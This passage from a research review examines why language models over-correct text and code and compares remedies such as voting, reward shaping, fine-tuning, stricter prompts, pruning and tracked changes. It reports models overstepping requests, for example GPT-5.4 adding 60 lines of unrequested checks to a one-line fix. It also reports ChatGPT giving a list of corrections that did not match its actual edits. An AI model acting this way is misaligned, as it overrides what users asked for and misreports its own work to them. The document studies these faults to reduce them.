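For every 100 corrections the text needed, Llama originally made about 62, along with 249 wrong edits. After voting, it made 33, along with 54 wrong edits. So voting removed nearly four-fifths of the wrong edits, but also nearly half of the right ones. Some of the improvement came from removing stray text, since Llama sometimes kept writing after finishing the correction.

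These results suggest that much of the rewording is random in its details. A model may write "shut" in one attempt and "shut down" in the next, and voting then removes both. But even among the edits that Llama made in all eight attempts, 62% didn't match the reference. Some of these must be valid alternatives, but the figure is high enough to suggest that the model also has a consistent tendency toward certain rewordings.

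Voting can't remove an error that the model makes every time. If a model always corrects "Marth" to "Martha", that edit gets every vote, even when the user means "Marthe". Agreement shows only that the model consistently chooses a word, so voting probably works better against casual rewording than against wrong substitutions.

Fonseca Cacho's experiments also tested whether a model's confidence is a good guide to which edits to reject, using a simple filter that rejected those the rewriting model had given a low probability. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfectly separating helpful edits from harmful ones, this filter scored 0.62 to 0.63, while the trained gate scored about 0.95. So the rewriting models were often about as confident in their harmful edits as in their helpful ones, as one would expect if they sometimes mistake unusual text for wrong text.

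Voting requires generating eight times as many corrections, though scores improved little beyond four to eight candidates. It also works badly on text with many errors. On essays by learners of German, it cut the recall of Google's Gemma 3 from 53.9% to 39.6% and lowered its F0.5 from 56.5 to 52.8. But it made the wording of the request matter a little less. When Goto and colleagues gave Gemma 2 ten different instructions, voting raised its average F0.5 on web text from 27.7 to 36.2, and the scores varied less.

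### Training that rewards polished prose

*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz, 2025) attributes over-correction to two stages of training. Models learn first to predict likely text and then to follow instructions, and both stages encourage fluent writing. This is plausible, especially since human raters tend to prefer fluent corrections. A direct test would compare the same model before and after it learns to follow instructions, but most of the evidence so far comes from experiments that add further training.

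The most detailed experiments of this kind use computer code. For *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. One program needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, most of them checks that nobody had asked for. Its version passed the same tests as the one-line repair.

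Let d be the share of the code that differs between two versions, C the program with the bug, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair. The unnecessary part of the edit is:

e = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a program scores each one. A failed repair scored −0.2. A working repair scored:

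0.1 − e

A working repair with an e above 0.3 therefore scored worse than a failed one. After this training, the model fixed 78.2% of the bugs with an average e of 0.050, compared with 73.5% and 0.189 when Zhu and colleagues rewarded it only for working repairs.

The second reward neither favored nor penalized long repairs, so the model kept making them. The same could happen with prose if raters judge only how good the corrected text is. A fluent rewrite would score at least as well as a careful repair, so training would not discourage the model from changing correct words.

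Training on ready-made examples of small repairs worked less well than reinforcement learning. The model fixed 93% of bugs of the kinds it was trained on but only 46% of bugs of new kinds, and it got much worse at general programming. Reinforcement learning avoided both problems. Training a small number of added weights worked nearly as well as retraining the whole model, so Zhu and colleagues describe minimal editing as a preference rather than a new skill.

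Experiments with prose also suggest that over-correction can be reduced fairly easily. CASS's *When Less is More*, a post from a research centre at Lancaster University, describes a study by Sumner and Dillon that used 1,000 short essays by Korean learners of English. To stop GPT-4o from over-correcting, the researchers gave it careful instructions, such as not to swap words for synonyms, and separately fine-tuned it, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning worked clearly better, and about 500 examples provided most of the benefit. The model with instructions kept going back to over-correcting. The post gives no scores, so the size of the difference isn't clear, and GPT-4o is an old model by December 2026.

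Another method, edit-level preference optimization, rewards or penalises individual edits instead of whole sentences. If a correction contains two good edits and one pointless one, the model can be rewarded for the good edits and penalised for the pointless one. Goto and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model trained in this way. On web text it had a precision of 42.8% and a recall of 47.0%, both higher than those of the newer Llama 3.1 8B with voting. Adding voting to the trained model hardly improved its F0.5 on learner writing and slightly lowered it on web text, so the training had probably already removed most of the edits that voting would remove.

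Few ordinary users can retrain a chatbot, and retraining needs good examples. Staruch and colleagues checked three standard collections of corrected learner sentences and estimated that at least 5% of the corrected versions were still wrong or incomplete.

### A request that implies there are errors

A model may also change correct text because it treats any text as if it must contain an error. Staruch and colleagues tested a version of this idea by varying how often correct sentences appeared in Gemma 2's training data.

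One version of the model was trained only on sentences with errors. A second was also trained on the correct sentences that made up about a third of the original collections. For a third version, the researchers used every corrected sentence as an extra example that needed no change. For instance, they added to the example that corrects "Alice have a cat" to "Alice has a cat" another in which "Alice has a cat" stays the same.

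| Training examples | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sentences with errors | 60.7% | 58.8% | 60.3 |
| Original mix | 69.0% | 57.1% | 66.2 |
| Original mix plus corrected sentences | 71.4% | 53.4% | 66.9 |

The model trained without any correct sentences found slightly more errors and made many more wrong edits. This is good evidence that a learned expectation of errors causes over-correction. It may also explain why special training for correction doesn't always help. The Chinese correction model that Kai and colleagues tested changed clean text more often than the general model it was based on.

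A request could create the same expectation without any training. In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) deliberately encouraged it. Their original prompt asked GPT-3.5 to keep the sentence structure as unchanged as possible, and they replaced that request with "find as many errors as you can". On one set of learner sentences, precision fell from 52.8% to 48.2% and recall rose from 51.7% to 54.8%. The request clearly mattered, but GPT-3.5 made many wrong edits even with the original prompt.

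Park and colleagues used the over-corrected text as the first step of a remedy called PoCO. A much smaller model, T5, receives the original and GPT-3.5's version and learns to remove the unnecessary changes. The researchers trained it on two target answers for each sentence. One was the full human correction. The other kept only the GPT-3.5 edits that matched the human correction and restored the original everywhere else.

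Suppose GPT-3.5 turns the library sentence into "The county may shut two libraries if costs rises." The first target is the full correction, "The county may close two libraries if costs rise." The second target is "The county may close two libraries if costs rises," which undoes "shut" but leaves the missed error "rises." Training on both teaches T5 to remove bad edits and to add missing ones.

On the main test of learner writing, T5 raised precision from 51.9% to 78.0%, while recall fell only from 69.4% to 67.8%. On the two other sets, pruning lowered recall more, by about 6 and 9.5 points.

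Park and colleagues also asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo to do the pruning instead. They showed each model the original, the over-corrected version and a more cautious correction, marked the differences, and warned against unnecessary changes. Precision fell and recall rose, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. The prompt still began with an instruction to correct any grammatical errors, which may be why the models looked for more errors.

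More recent models follow instructions about minimal edits much better. Karpo and Chernodub tested seven models in 2026 and found that a strict instruction raised F0.5 by 1.1 to 10.9 points for all but Claude Opus 4.6. The instruction also lowered recall by 6 to 22 points. Adding eight worked examples and a list of 25 error types recovered about half of the recall that Claude Opus 4.6 had lost. With its best instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3 on a standard test, almost matching the 78.7 of the best single specially trained model. That instruction listed what to fix and what to leave alone, and included an example that needed no correction.

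Instructions worked much better in this study than in the Lancaster one. The studies used different texts and methods, but the newer models probably account for much of the difference. Training may make models tend to polish text, but a specific enough instruction can largely prevent this in recent models.

Karpo and Chernodub also found, to their surprise, that models changed fewer words when they received several sentences in a numbered list instead of one at a time. They suggest this happens because each sentence gets less of the model's attention. Another possibility is that a request containing a single sentence implies that the sentence is wrong, while a request containing 20 sentences doesn't imply that all of them are. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

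The experiments with code show that models can over-edit even without a false expectation of errors. Every program in the main test contained a bug, and the models still changed far more than they needed to. Zhu and colleagues argue that the user wants a local repair, but the model treats the task as producing the most robust program it can.

When the request also told the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average e fell from 0.195 to 0.131. It fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings. The share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Bigger models and models that reasoned before answering didn't reliably make smaller edits, so greater ability alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

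Even with the instruction, about two-thirds of the unnecessary editing remained. The effect was similar for personal stories, where a request to keep the author's voice reduced changes in style by 32%. In the tests on dictated speech, Gemini 2.5 Flash damaged correct drafts despite strict instructions. A better request is the easiest remedy to try, but the meaning of the text may still change.

### The cost in missed errors

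A model that makes fewer edits will usually miss more errors too. To compare the remedies, it helps to convert their scores into numbers of edits. If P is precision and R is recall, then for every 100 corrections that a text needs, a model makes:

right edits = 100R

wrong edits = 100R(1 − P)/P

The table covers tests on English learners' sentences. The first three rows use one set of sentences and the last two use another, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

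| Remedy | Model | Right edits, before → after | Wrong edits, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to make minimal edits | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 → 31 | 38 → 13 |
| Same instruction with error list and examples | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51 → 41 | 38 → 21 |
| Correct sentences added to training | Gemma 2 | 59 → 57 | 38 → 26 |
| Voting among eight attempts | Llama 3.1 8B | 62 → 52 | 56 → 25 |
| Over-correcting, then pruning | GPT-3.5 and T5 | 69 → 68 | 64 → 19 |

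Only pruning removed a larger share of wrong edits than the plain instruction, but the instruction also prevented about four right edits for every five wrong ones. It seems to have made the model less likely to make any edit, right or wrong. The training and pruning remedies lost far fewer right edits, so they must have been better at separating right edits from wrong ones.

The best choice depends on the text. A learner with 100 errors in an essay may prefer a few odd changes to 20 more missed errors, while a lawyer checking a finished contract would probably rather miss the errors than risk the odd changes. None of these experiments reports whether the remedies remove harmful edits as often as harmless ones. Voting could easily remove harmful edits less often if the model makes the same wrong guess every time.

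### Showing the user what changed

A program can compare the corrected text with the original and mark every difference, as track changes does in a word processor. This works whatever caused the unwanted edits, and it leaves the decision to the writer, the only person who knows what the text was meant to say. A writer who sees that "Marthe" has become "Martha" can reject the change immediately.

The program should compare the original and corrected texts itself instead of asking the chatbot what it changed. When ChatGPT corrected North Sámi, its list of corrections didn't always match its corrected text.

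There is little evidence about how well marked changes work in practice. The closest comes from a study of code in which three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs and chose the one that was easier to review. In about 95% of the cases with a clear majority, most of the developers chose the repair with less unnecessary editing. So people find small edits easier to check, but the study doesn't show that small edits help them catch more errors, because the developers weren't looking for errors.

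The Lancaster post argues that a minimal correction shows students what was wrong, while a fluent rewrite of the whole sentence hides the mistake among other changes. For example, if a student writes "I enjoy to watch movies", a minimal correction changes only "to watch" to "watching". This fits a well-known theory that people learn a grammatical form when they consciously notice it, but the post doesn't report whether the students noticed or learned more.

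In a useful experiment, researchers would give people corrected versions of their own texts, with a few harmful changes added, and mark the changes for only half of the participants. They could then count how many harmful changes and how many good corrections each group rejected.

Marking changes may help least when there are many and most are unnecessary, as in the estimate for a published Chinese text. Someone who has rejected 20 pointless synonyms may well click "accept all" before reaching a changed name. Marking changes would therefore probably work best when combined with a way to reduce their number.
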